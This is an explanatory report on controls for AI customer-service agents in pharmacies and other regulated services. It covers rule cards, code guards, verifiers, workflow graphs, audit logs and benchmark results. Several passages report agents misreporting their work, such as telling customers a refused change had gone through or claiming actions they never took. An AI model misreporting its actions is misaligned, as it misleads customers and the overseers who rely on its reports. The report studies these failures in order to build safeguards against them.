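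The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early update, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. An outside team that tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities, which the office judged unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic argues that with AI renewals, fewer people will stop taking their medicine because a prescription ran out. That is plausible, but to support the claim the company would have to show that patients in the pilot miss fewer doses than they otherwise would.

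The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, notes that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. This is encouraging, but Doctronic's own physicians made the judgements, using information the AI had gathered. If a patient on a blood thinner had black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, and the AI never asked about them, the physicians would not know. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

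The samples are also small for detecting rare harm. If an AI makes no serious mistakes in 250 renewals, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. For Nolla's first 100 patients, that limit is about 3%. Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months after launch, so a physician checked every renewal in its published figures, which therefore don't show how well the AI does when nobody checks first.

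### Why medical bodies object

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of Doctronic's pilot only after it had gone live. In a letter of 20 April, 11 members urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately, arguing that each refill requires a clinician to look for side effects, new drug interactions and signs that the drug has stopped working. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months, and noted that Doctronic's list includes blood thinners.

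The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, which answers the objection only for the first phase. The state also noted that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI has to ask about side effects, allergies and whether the drug still works. The two sides have since set up a working group.

The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June that agreement rates by themselves don't prove that an AI is safe to work alone. It called for independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the system misses clinically important problems, and warned that automation bias could affect the reviewers. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that any clinical decision made without appropriate physician oversight puts patients at risk.

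Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, told Perrone that economic fears drive much of the resistance. Even if he is right, that doesn't make it safer for an agent to renew prescriptions for blood thinners.

The fairest comparison is with how clinicians renew prescriptions now, often without seeing the patient. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered that comparison in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) when it examined whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record. The state's later presentation lists improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot. Access to the record would help address the objection that a patient's history may have changed, if someone has recorded the change. To detect an undiagnosed stomach ulcer, the AI still depends on asking the right question and on the patient's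 answer.

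## How a legal rule becomes a control in the software

A pharmacy may decide that its agent can report a refill's status but can't release the refill. It then has to turn that decision, and the law behind it, into something the software can enforce. The translation takes six steps, shown here for HIPAA's rule on verifying people who ask for health information:

1. Legal text: under section 164.514(h), a covered entity must verify the identity and authority of anyone who requests protected health information, unless it already knows them.
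2. Duty: find out who is asking, and whether that person may know, before answering.
3. Condition of application: someone asks about a particular patient's refill.
4. Required behaviour: the agent sends a one-time code to the phone number on file and waits for the correct reply before it looks up the refill.
5. Observable evidence: the log shows that the code service accepted a code for this patient, and that the lookup came afterwards.
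6. Check: ordinary program code searches for the accepted code and refuses the lookup if there isn't one.

Much of the interpretation happens at the fourth step. HIPAA does not specify the method, so the pharmacy should record the one-time code as its own choice. A later employee can then tell which parts the company may change without asking a lawyer. *CXBench* separates legal requirements from design choices in its banking tasks, where the notice about written confirmation comes from Regulation E and the customer's approval of the draft filing is the benchmark's own control.

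*Code-as-Auditor* (2026), a method for turning regulations into program code, similarly divides each provision into a condition for applying, a condition for complying and an effect. It also tests whether each condition is concrete enough for a yes-or-no answer. For example, "The code service accepted a code in the last 15 minutes" passes this test, while "The company took reasonable steps" does not.

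### A complete rule card

The following card is for an American pharmacy that HIPAA covers. The time limit and the number of attempts are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title and version | Verify identity before giving refill status, version 3 |
| Source | HIPAA Privacy Rule, section 164.514(h) |
| Duty | Verify the identity and authority of anyone who asks for a patient's health information |
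| Applies when | Anyone asks whether a patient's refill is due, ready, sent or late |
| Does not apply when | The question is general, such as "How long do refills usually take?" |
| Required behaviour | Send a code to the phone number already on file and receive it back before the lookup. Anyone other than the patient must prove their own identity and have a recorded permission that covers refills |
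| Forbidden behaviour | Stating a name, birth date, address or drug from the record before verification |
| Evidence | The code service's acceptance, with patient number and time; the permission, if someone else is asking; a later lookup for the same patient |
| Check before the lookup | Code confirms that the patient numbers match, the acceptance is under 15 minutes old, and nobody has changed the phone number during this conversation |
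| Check on the reply | Code searches for details from the record, and a verifier looks for paraphrases such as "your weekly injection" |
| If a check fails | Refuse the lookup, allow two more attempts, then offer a member of staff |
| Company's own choices | One-time codes, the 15-minute limit, the number of attempts |
| Place and dates | All US states; start date, review date and responsible employee |
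| Tests | Correct code: give the status. No code: refuse. Husband without permission: refuse. New phone number added in this chat: refuse. General question: answer without a code |

The forbidden-behaviour row covers a mistake that polite agents easily make, which is to reveal the details they are supposed to check. If the agent asks "Is that Maria Lopez, born on 4 May?", a stranger can pass the check by saying yes. A contact-centre checklist reproduced in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) therefore has the agent ask for such details and confirm them only after the caller has given them.

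Software can enforce a card perfectly even when the card is badly written. The telehealth policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle emotional customers, has the agent "authenticate" a patient by finding her record from an email address, or from her name and date of birth. The agent may then discuss her medical records. Her husband would know these details, so an agent that followed the policy without error would discuss her records with him.

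So someone who knows the law has to approve each card. *CXBench* extracted 55 obligations from regulatory texts, merged them into 53 cards and had three senior software engineers review each one. Their review may be enough for a benchmark, but a pharmacy should have a lawyer confirm the duty and a pharmacist confirm that the required behaviour makes sense at the counter.

### Rules about data and rules about speech

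Program code can compare two patient numbers, but it can't reliably tell whether "fine, whatever" means a customer agrees to a charge. Before choosing a control, the company needs to know what kind of evidence the rule depends on.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, sorted the 43 rules in a simulated airline's customer service policy. Software can check 14 of them from the agent's request alone, such as the limit of five passengers per booking. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. In the researchers' catalogue, ten of these depend only on a lookup, for example of whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip, so code could check 24 rules in total. The remaining 19 depend at least partly on what someone said.

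A pharmacy's rules divide in the same way. A record shows whether a refill is due, but whether the wife agreed to let her husband manage deliveries, and whether the agent's reply amounted to dosing advice, depend on what each of them said.

A company can sometimes record a customer's confirmation directly, so that a model doesn't have to interpret it. For example, the chat window can show the new address above a "Confirm" button, and a phone agent can ask for a key press. In *CXBench*'s default set-up, the agent can only prepare a draft. The surrounding software submits it after the customer has confirmed the listed fields, and only if the submitted values match the confirmed ones. This kind of control doesn't work for dosing advice, because the agent breaks the rule by giving the advice at all.

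*TellOnce* (2026), a system for agents that write software, sorts each rule it learns into one of four groups. It checks simple rules with code and rules about meaning with a language model. It turns clear rules that it can't check reliably into guidance, and leaves ambiguous rules inactive. Before activating a check, it generates examples that comply with the rule, examples that violate it, and examples where it doesn't apply, and the check must classify all of them correctly. A pharmacy could copy this procedure, except that it can't leave a legal duty inactive just because the wording is unclear. It must either get legal advice or keep the agent away from that task.

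### Where the software can enforce a rule

| Enforcement point | What it can guarantee | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Nothing, though they make compliance likelier | That the model follows them every time |
| Approved answers | Exact wording, if the software inserts the text itself | That the answer fits the question |
| Limited tool permissions | The agent can't reach data or actions for which it has no tool | Proper use of the tools it has |
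| Deterministic checks on tool calls | No request that breaks the coded rule goes through | That the code matches the law, or that its facts are true |
| Verifier that reads the dialogue | Nothing for certain, but it can catch meanings that code misses | A correct verdict every time |
| Workflow graph | The order of steps, if code blocks every step taken too early | That the customer's problem fits the graph |
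| Human approval | The action waits until a person approves it | That the person examined the case |

Researchers have tested several of these controls on agents, mostly outside medicine. The experiments below used simulated airlines, shops, phone companies and lenders, with language models playing the customers. Many of the scores are PASS^4, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all four attempts.

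Instructions are the easiest control to add, but also the weakest. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asked for something the policy forbids. With the policy in its instructions, the agent handled 45% of attempts correctly, but it got only 22.7% of the tasks right in all ten attempts. Repeating the entire policy before each action raised the share of tasks it got right every time to only 27.3%.

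Approved answers suit disclosures and emergency messages. The software should insert the text directly, because a model asked to repeat a passage may shorten it. The remaining risk is sending a correct passage in the wrong situation, such as giving the missed-dose rule to someone who took a double dose.

Permissions matter even when the agent says nothing improper. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) planted traceable identifiers in synthetic patient records, gave agents clinical tasks that didn't require those identifiers, and compared what each agent retrieved with what appeared in its final answer. An agent can retrieve identifiers without revealing them, so a company that inspects only the replies will miss the access. For refill status, the pharmacy can build a tool that returns only "sent", "waiting" or "delayed". The surrounding software, not the model, should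 supply the patient number from the completed identity check, so that a customer can't talk the agent into looking up somebody else.

### Deterministic checks on tool calls

ToolGuard, the system that Zwerdling and colleagues built at IBM Research, works in two phases. Before launch, a language model reads the policy document, assigns each rule to the tools it affects, and writes code for each tool, called a guard. It also writes examples of compliance and violation, turns them into tests, and rewrites the guard until the guard passes or the attempts run out. During a conversation, the guard runs just before its tool. If the request breaks a rule, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its plan.

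On the 22 tasks, ToolGuard raised the share of correct attempts from 45% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks that the agent got right all ten times from 22.7% to 50%. But the guards contained mistakes, which they repeat whenever the same case comes up. When people assigned the rules to tools, guards generated by the best model passed an average of 82% of 61 hand-written tests. When a model also assigned the rules, they passed 75%.

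Winston, Winston and Just instead wrote the airline's policy as logical formulas. In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), a program called a solver blocks any proposed action that is inconsistent with the formulas. About half of the agent's attempted changes to records were invalid without the solver, compared with 29% with it. The agent also made fewer correct changes with the solver, so its overall success rate barely improved.

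The researchers' attempts to automate the translation show how errors can arise when a legal rule is turned into code. One tool produced about 600 lines of logic that, according to a language model acting as judge, covered around 95% of the policy. The logic included a rule that customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking but no rule against cancelling later, so the solver allowed late cancellations. A human reader would infer the missing "only". The researchers had to correct the formulas by hand. A pharmacy would make the same error by coding "the agent may give the status if the caller returns the code" instead of "only if".

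A language model also extracted the facts that the solver used. If it wrongly marks a caller as having passed the identity check, the solver's answer will be wrong even though its logic is sound. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into similar checks, accepts facts only from real tool results and from what the user wrote, never from the agent's own statements. Its checks take microseconds and need no call to a language model. For identity, a pharmacy should be stricter and ignore what the user wrote, since writing "I'm his wife" doesn't prove it.

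Such checks don't always make the agent less useful to the customer. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking a forbidden action can raise the number of tasks an agent completes, because a wrong change may corrupt a record so badly that the agent can't finish the job.

Checks on single actions can also miss violations that result from several actions together, as *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes. For example, if a pharmacy's refill and appointment systems each send a patient two exempt texts in a week, each system stays under the weekly limit of three, but the patient gets four.

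### A verifier that reads the conversation

PolicyGuard adds a second language model, the verifier, to check changes to records. Whenever the agent tries to change a record, the verifier receives the proposed change, the policy, a checklist for the tool the agent is using and the whole conversation. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the change. If it blocks the change, it sends the agent an explanation of what is missing, for example that the customer hasn't yet seen the full price.

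Kang, Yu and Hwang compared PolicyGuard with the ToolGuard code on all 50 airline tasks. They later built PolicyGuide, which tracks the whole procedure, and tested it on the same tasks. These are the PASS^4 scores:

| Agent's model | Instructions only | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 68% |

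ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse, mainly because it blocked changes that the policy allowed. Zwerdling and colleagues write that a guard has access to the conversation history, but Kang and colleagues report that the generated guards don't receive it. Without that history, a guard can't check whether the customer agreed to a change, so it has to either block the change or allow it unchecked.

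Access to the conversation also made a large difference to the verifier. When the researchers hid the dialogue from a simpler version of PolicyGuard, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks that required a permitted change. With the dialogue, it succeeded in 26% of attempts.

PolicyGuard wrongly blocked some actions and wrongly allowed others. One verifier rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the customer hadn't replied with the single word "yes". Another accepted the agent's claim that a certain flight existed, and only the booking system's check stopped the change. The automatically generated checklist fully captured 34 of the 43 airline rules, partly captured eight and left one out. It also listed a free allowance of three bags for some passengers when the policy allowed four.

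The verifier added roughly one cent and, depending on the model, 13 to 45 seconds to each task. With GPT 5.4, a typical check took about eight seconds, which is a long silence on a phone call. A smaller verifier cut that to 2.6 seconds but lowered the PASS^4 score from 58% to 52%.

PolicyGuard as tested would not protect a pharmacy from two of its main risks. The verifier runs only when the agent tries to change something, so the agent could look up a refill and tell the wrong person its status without any check. The agent could also advise a customer to inject a dose tonight without using a tool, and the verifier would not run then either. To catch such advice, the pharmacy would have to run a verifier on each reply before the customer sees it, which would delay every reply. Kang and colleagues note that clinical policies would need separate testing.

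### Workflow graphs and human approval

Some rules govern the order of steps, so a check at the final step comes too late. To take an overdue payment, the simulated phone company's agent must confirm that the bill is overdue, send a payment request, wait for the customer to accept it, take the payment, and then check that the bill shows as paid. In *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), 27 of the phone company's 50 rules require steps in a set order, compared with two of the airline's 43 and one of the shop's 28.

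PolicyGuide converts the written policy into a workflow graph, a map of the permitted steps and the branches between them. Before the agent answers each customer message, a verifier finds each open request's position in the graph and gives the agent the next step. Ordinary code stores these positions, so the agent doesn't have to keep track of them.

With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuide raised the mean PASS^4 score across three domains from 0.42 to 0.62. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the score rose from 0.19 to 0.61. The airline score rose from 0.46 to 0.62, but the shop score rose only from 0.60 to 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. PolicyGuard, which checks only the final action, reached 0.20 in telecom. So a graph helps most where the rules prescribe an order. A refill status request needs one identity check before one lookup, which a simple guard can enforce. An insurance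 enrolment, with its disclosures, agreed scope and final confirmation, looks more like the telecom procedures.

Giving the agent the graph wasn't enough. When the researchers put the graph in the agent's own instructions and removed the outside verifier, the score on a smaller set of shop tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.35. On the matching telecom tasks it rose from 0.25 to 0.33, compared with 0.68 for the complete system.

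PolicyGuide cost $0.34 to $0.56 per task and made conversations take about five and a half times as long. A shop task went from 35 seconds to more than three minutes. It also stops only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so if the agent immediately tries again, the change goes through. If the verifier crashes, the conversation continues without it. The PolicyGuide paper advises against using it as the only control for high-stakes actions, so a pharmacy would still need a guard in code on its address tool.

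A simpler way to use a workflow is to show the agent only one step at a time. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated conversations in online retail, loan applications and telecom. One agent had the whole procedure in a fixed prompt. For the other, software replaced the prompt after each step and offered only the tools for the current step. A conversation scored zero if the agent missed, added or misordered a single tool call. Otherwise, the score was the share of details in its tool calls that were correct.

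| Model | Static prompt | Dynamic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 | 0.330 |

GPT-4o-mini with dynamic prompts beat the larger GPT-4o with a static one. When the customer supplied everything and all the tools worked, GPT-4o scored 0.87 with either design. The dynamic prompts helped when something went wrong. If a tool failed, the score was 0.86 with dynamic prompts and 0.51 with a static one, because the dynamic design made the agent stop instead of carrying on without the result. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may need less help. The researchers work for Observe.AI, a contact-centre software company that uses the dynamic design on more than 6,000 calls a day, but they don't compare the two designs on those calls.

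An agent that can see only the "change address" step may ignore a customer who mentions vomiting, a weakness of the one-step design that JourneyBench didn't test. The screen for danger signs therefore has to run outside the workflow, on every message.

Human approval is easy to build. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) checks the agent's planned actions for sensitive tools and, if it finds one, pauses until someone approves. A company can also configure it to approve automatically. If an insurer used that setting for refusals of care, no person would review them, even though the software had an approval step. A human reviewer may also approve whatever appears on the screen, so the approval page should show the evidence as well as the agent's conclusion.

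### The semaglutide message, step by step

Suppose the semaglutide customer messages her pharmacy's chat at seven in the evening about the late refill, the double dose and the address change. A pharmacist is on duty, and the customer's next injection is due tonight. The chat's greeting included a notice that she was talking to an AI.

1. Urgent symptom. The danger screen runs before the agent does anything else and flags vomiting after a double dose. Ordinary code alerts the pharmacist and inserts a message that the pharmacy's clinicians have approved:

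"I'm getting a pharmacist for you now. For advice while you wait, call Poison Help at 1-800-222-1222. If you faint, have trouble breathing or can't be woken properly, you or someone with you should call 911."

   This step doesn't wait for an identity check, because the message reveals nothing from her record.

2. Identity. The agent uses the waiting time to verify her:

"I've sent a code to the phone number on your account. Please type it here so that the pharmacist and I can open your record."

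   It doesn't mention her name or the number. If she can't find her phone, the pharmacist still joins the chat.

3. Refill status. The code service accepts her code, so the guard permits the lookup, and the tool returns "waiting". The agent replies:

   "Your refill hasn't been sent yet. A pharmacist needs to review it first, because you've told us about a double dose."

The second sentence is true only because the software has placed a hold on the refill. If the agent made the promise without making the tool call, the warehouse could ship the parcel in the morning.

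4. Dose question. She asks, "Should I skip tonight's injection?" The agent may answer:

   "I can't advise you on tonight's dose. I've passed your question to the pharmacist and marked it urgent."

A verifier checks this reply before she sees it. It would block "take your next dose on the usual day", which is the label's advice for a missed dose. If the agent only refuses, she might inject while she waits. "Please speak to the pharmacist before your next injection" is safer, but it comes close to individual advice. The pharmacy's clinicians should decide in advance whether the agent may say it and, if so, set the exact wording.

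5. Husband's authority. She is in the chat and has proved who she is, so the agent can offer the simplest solution:

"You can change the address yourself now. If you'd like your husband to manage deliveries, I can record your permission. He could then change the address, but I wouldn't tell him what you're taking."

If she gives the new address, the software shows it with a "Confirm" button and saves exactly what she confirms. If she authorises her husband instead, it records his name, the limits of his permission and the date. The address tool accepts a request from him only if that record exists and he has passed his own identity check. An out-of-state address puts a second hold on the shipment until someone has checked the licences.

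6. Report and log. The software copies her exact words to the staff who handle adverse events, who may report them voluntarily. The agent tells her:

   "I've recorded what you told us about the double dose and the vomiting. Our safety staff may contact you with questions."

   It doesn't promise a report to the FDA, since an employee still has to decide on that.

The pharmacist takes over as soon as she is free, even between the second and third steps. The agent then stops, and the unfinished items go into the hand-off note. If a company built the whole conversation as one fixed workflow, she might have to wait while the customer finished typing an address.

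When one control fails, the others only partly compensate. If the danger screen misses the vomiting, the guard on the refill tool won't hold the shipment either, because both depend on the same flag. A pharmacist would still check the prescription before dispensing, but might not know about the double dose. The pharmacy could reduce that risk by having the agent ask, before any semaglutide refill, whether the customer has taken the drug as prescribed.

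### Keeping the rules current

Each rule card needs a place, a start date and an end date so that the software can apply the right version to each customer. The deadline for giving patients their own records falls from 30 days to 15 on 19 July 2027. The pharmacy can write the new card now and store it alongside the current one until then, but it also has to decide which card governs a request that arrives on 10 July and is still open on the 19th. State rules need dated cards too. Georgia's law on AI in coverage refusals, for example, takes effect in January 2027, so an insurer needs a Georgia card that stays inactive until then. If a customer's location is unknown, the agent should ask for it or apply the strictest version.

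Old versions of a rule tend to remain in places people forget to update. A 30-day deadline may appear in the prompt, a help article, the verifier's checklist and the program code, and someone who updates only three of them leaves the agent with two conflicting deadlines. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) tests whether a language model can find such copies in a customer-support bot's files. The model receives the files and a list that mixes active rules with old, draft and look-alike versions, and must find where each one appears, if at all. A pharmacy could run the same search after every rule change, looking for the old "30 days" as well as the new "15 days". The rule card should list every place that holds a copy.

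When the company changes the agent's model, it should rerun the tests on every card, even if no rule has changed. In the airline tests, the same ToolGuard code raised GPT 5.4's score by six percentage points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14, so a control that helped the old model can hinder the new one. The company should run each test several times, because an agent that passes once may fail on the next attempt. It should also retest when it replaces the verifier's model, rewrites the prompt or adds a tool. *MANTRA* generates compliance tests from written manuals in a form that software can mark, which could make frequent retesting affordable. Employees would still have to confirm that the tests reflect the manual.

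ToolGuard is already available to developers through Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*, which generates the guard code once and reuses it to speed up later runs. If a developer edits the policy without regenerating the guards, the agent continues to follow the old rules.

### A log that an auditor can follow

Months later, an auditor may ask why the agent gave this customer her refill status, or why it said nothing about tonight's dose. Running the conversation again won't settle the question, because a language model can give a different reply to the same message. The log has to contain what happened at the time. *CXBench* records messages, tool calls, results, confirmations and submissions in order, in a log to which the software can add entries but never alter them. For the semaglutide customer, part of such a log could read:

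| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 19:02:10 | Customer's message, word for word |
| 19:02:11 | Danger screen flags vomiting after double dose; symptom list version 12 |
| 19:02:12 | Software sends approved emergency text, version 4, and alerts pharmacist |
| 19:03:40 | Code service accepts code for patient 4471 |
| 19:03:42 | Agent requests refill status for patient 4471; identity card version 3 permits it; tool returns "waiting" |
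| 19:03:43 | Software places hold on refill |
| 19:04:20 | Verifier blocks draft reply about tonight's dose; log keeps the draft and the reason |
| 19:04:22 | Agent sends permitted reply |
| 19:05:05 | Pharmacist accepts the conversation |

Each entry should also identify the versions of the agent's model, the prompt and the verifier. The auditor can then rerun the deterministic identity check on the recorded facts and should get the same verdict. The verifier's verdict can't be reproduced this way, so the log has to keep the verifier's input and output. Any explanation the agent later gives for its action is new text, not a record of the decision.

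The blocked draft at 19:04:20 is worth keeping because it shows that the agent drafted dosing advice, even though the customer never saw it. A rise in such drafts after a model change would be an early warning. The draft, like most of the log, is also protected health information, so the usual access limits and vendor contracts apply.

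## How well agents follow the rules in tests

A bank may require a customer who reports an unauthorised payment by phone to confirm the report in writing. If it does, Regulation E requires the bank to tell her so when she makes the report and give her the address to write to. In the opening example of *CXBench*, two AI agents file the same dispute, but only one gives this notice. The omission could cost the customer money, because a bank that takes more than ten business days to investigate normally has to credit the disputed amount in the meantime, but not if it required written confirmation and didn't receive it in time.

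A test that checked only the bank's records would pass both agents. The second agent achieved the right outcome but failed on process compliance because it did not follow the required steps. *CXBench* calls such a run a false-pass.

### tau-bench and repeated attempts

Many current tests of customer service agents build on *τ-bench* (pronounced "tau-bench"), a benchmark from Sierra, a company that sells such agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) gave each agent a written policy, a set of tools and a customer played by GPT-4. The benchmark had 115 tasks at a simulated online shop and 50 at a simulated airline. After each conversation, a program compared the company's database with the only correct final state and checked whether the agent had given the customer any required facts, such as the size of a refund.

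This method is fast and objective. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass even if it broke the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

They also introduced PASS^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to pick k successful attempts divided by the number of ways to pick any k attempts. An agent that succeeds in six attempts out of eight has a success rate of 75%, but its PASS^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Tests of code-writing models often use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which would be 100% here for k = 4. That measure suits coding, where a programmer can keep whichever attempt works, but not customer service, where the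 customer gets only one conversation.

GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on average and about 25% of them in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and a company that finds such tasks in its own tests can give them to staff.

Later work measured what the database check misses. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three newer models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 check the runs that the benchmark counted as successes for violations such as misstating the policy or claiming to have done something the agent hadn't. It found violations in between 27% and 78% of the successes. GPT-5's own PASS^4 on the retail tasks was 58% under the original scoring, but once violations counted as failures, no model exceeded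 24%. All three models had perfect scores for using the right customer's account and protecting personal data. GPT-5 was judging its own runs as well as the other models'. Cao and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark, including successes that happened only because the simulated customer misbehaved.

A later version, τ³-bench, still doesn't check compliance with every policy, so *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) added its own compliance labels before using it.

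### What CXBench found

*CXBench*, from October 2026, scores outcome and process separately. It has 20 tasks in each of six regulated domains, and its process checks come from 53 rule cards. Seven models attempted each task once, with GPT-5.4 mini playing the customer. Of the 840 runs, 582 (69.3%) reached the right outcome, but only 116 (13.8%) also passed every process check. The other 466 of those 582 were false-passes, meaning they broke at least one of the benchmark's rules. False-passes made up 55.5% of all runs and four out of five runs with the right outcome.

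| Domain | Right outcome | Right outcome and process | False-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% | 88.6% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% | 80.0% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% | 62.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% | 40.7% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% | 11.4% |

GLM-5.1 did best, passing both the outcome and process checks in 21.7% of its runs, and GPT-4o mini did worst, with 2.5%. Scoring the process also changed the ranking. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached the right outcome more often than GPT-5.4 (77.5% against 64.2%), but it passed both checks less often (13.3% against 20.8%). With 120 runs per model, that 7.5-point gap in passing both checks could be due to chance. Only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons between models were statistically significant.

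In healthcare, only 19 of 140 runs reached the right outcome, and three of those also passed on process. *CXBench* doesn't explain why so few succeeded. The same models did well in other domains, which suggests that the problem lies in the healthcare tasks. They may be harder, or their outcome check may reject acceptable results. The appendices show that agents had fewer tools in healthcare than in any other domain (12, compared with 20 in banking), but this probably isn't the cause, because agents handling government benefits had only 14 and reached the right outcome in 84.3% of runs. Until someone examines the failed runs, the healthcare figure is weak evidence of how a pharmacy's agent would perform.

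*CXBench* singles out a recurring failure in insurance runs. Agents were supposed to read the policy summary before checking whether the person reporting a claim had the authority to do so, and 47 false-passes broke this rule. The required order comes from an institutional procedure, not the cited regulations, so breaking it isn't necessarily illegal. In one insurance run, the agent gave the required notices with its first draft but didn't clearly repeat them after correcting it. The agent also never checked whether the person had the authority to report the claim. The customer confirmed the corrected draft, and the software filed exactly the right request.

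### How far to trust the 13.8%

*CXBench* fails a run for any violation, however minor. An agent that meets each requirement 85% of the time would therefore pass only about 20% of runs with ten independent requirements. The 13.8% is the share of runs in which the graders found nothing wrong, and not all of the other runs were harmful or unlawful.

Most of the false-passes also depend on a language model's judgement. Program code and a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded each run, and the judge alone objected in 329 of the 466 false-passes. On 120 runs that an expert had also graded, the judge agreed with the expert 88% of the time. However, the expert failed 93 of those runs, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed 78% of the time. When the two disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient, passing ten runs that the expert had failed and failing four that the expert had passed. The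 expert was a software engineer, not a lawyer. The researchers had also used the same 120 runs to refine the judge, so the 88% probably overstates how often it would agree with the expert on new runs.

When the researchers used the newer GPT-6 Astra as the judge for 720 of the runs, the share passing both checks rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on which model is the judge, although both models could be making the same mistake.

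Preventing an agent from submitting drafts itself guarantees that the customer has confirmed what the software files, but it doesn't appear to make the agent better at giving notices or following other steps. In the benchmark, GPT-5.4 passed both checks in 20.8% of runs when the surrounding software submitted the confirmed drafts, as it does by default, and in 0.8% when the agent could submit them itself. Most of the gap came from scoring checks that penalised direct submission as such. Without those checks, the figures were 20.8% and 18.3%, or 25 runs against 22, a difference that could easily be chance.

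### Newer models and real procedures

The models that *CXBench* tested as agents were not the strongest of late 2026, but *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes stronger ones. It gave 19 models 41 workplace requests, three times each. Some requests contained a trap, such as a support ticket in which the customer says the company has already approved a 20% credit. A customer can't approve a credit, so an agent that reports it as approved commits a violation.

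The best four models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Nova Pro and Gemini 4 Argon, committed violations in 22% to 24% of the runs they answered. Typically, the software refused a change and the agent then told the customer or a colleague that it had gone through. The tasks were designed to provoke violations, so the rate in ordinary service would probably be lower. But this kind of failure matters to any company that relies on checks in program code. If a check blocks an unauthorised address change and the agent says "All done", the account is protected, but the customer is waiting for a parcel that will go to the old address. It is safer to have the software, rather than the agent, write the confirmation from the result of the tool call.

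*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study from the business phone company Dialpad, tested 17 models on 500 simulated conversations. The conversations were based on common procedures extracted from about 350,000 transcripts of real customer service calls. GPT-5.4 ranked first with every judge, but its pass rate was 33.8% when GPT-5.5 judged the runs and 58.6% when Gemma 4 did.

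The five judges agreed on 84% of verdicts on average, but many of those were failures that were easy to spot. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A vendor could therefore raise its advertised compliance rate by more than 20 percentage points just by choosing a different judge. A purely rule-based check was even more lenient, passing GPT-5.4 in 90.6% of runs, because it tested only whether the agent had called the required tools, recovered from calls to unavailable ones and ended the conversation.

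GPT-5.4 averaged 4.7 out of 5 for respecting explicit prohibitions and 3.5 for following the procedure, so it was more likely to skip a step than to do something forbidden. The models' reasoning was kept to a minimum where possible, so a company that allows more reasoning might get better results.

### Tests with simulated patients

Amazon researchers have built a test specifically for agents that serve patients. Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAgentBench*, ran ten models through the same 1,200 scenarios with 15 tools for appointments, prescriptions, telehealth and account details. Two judge models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. An average of 3, or "adequate", was a pass. These are the pass rates of four of the models on three dimensions:

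| Model | Clinical safety | Workflow accuracy | Triage quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 95% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 56% | 58% | 32% |

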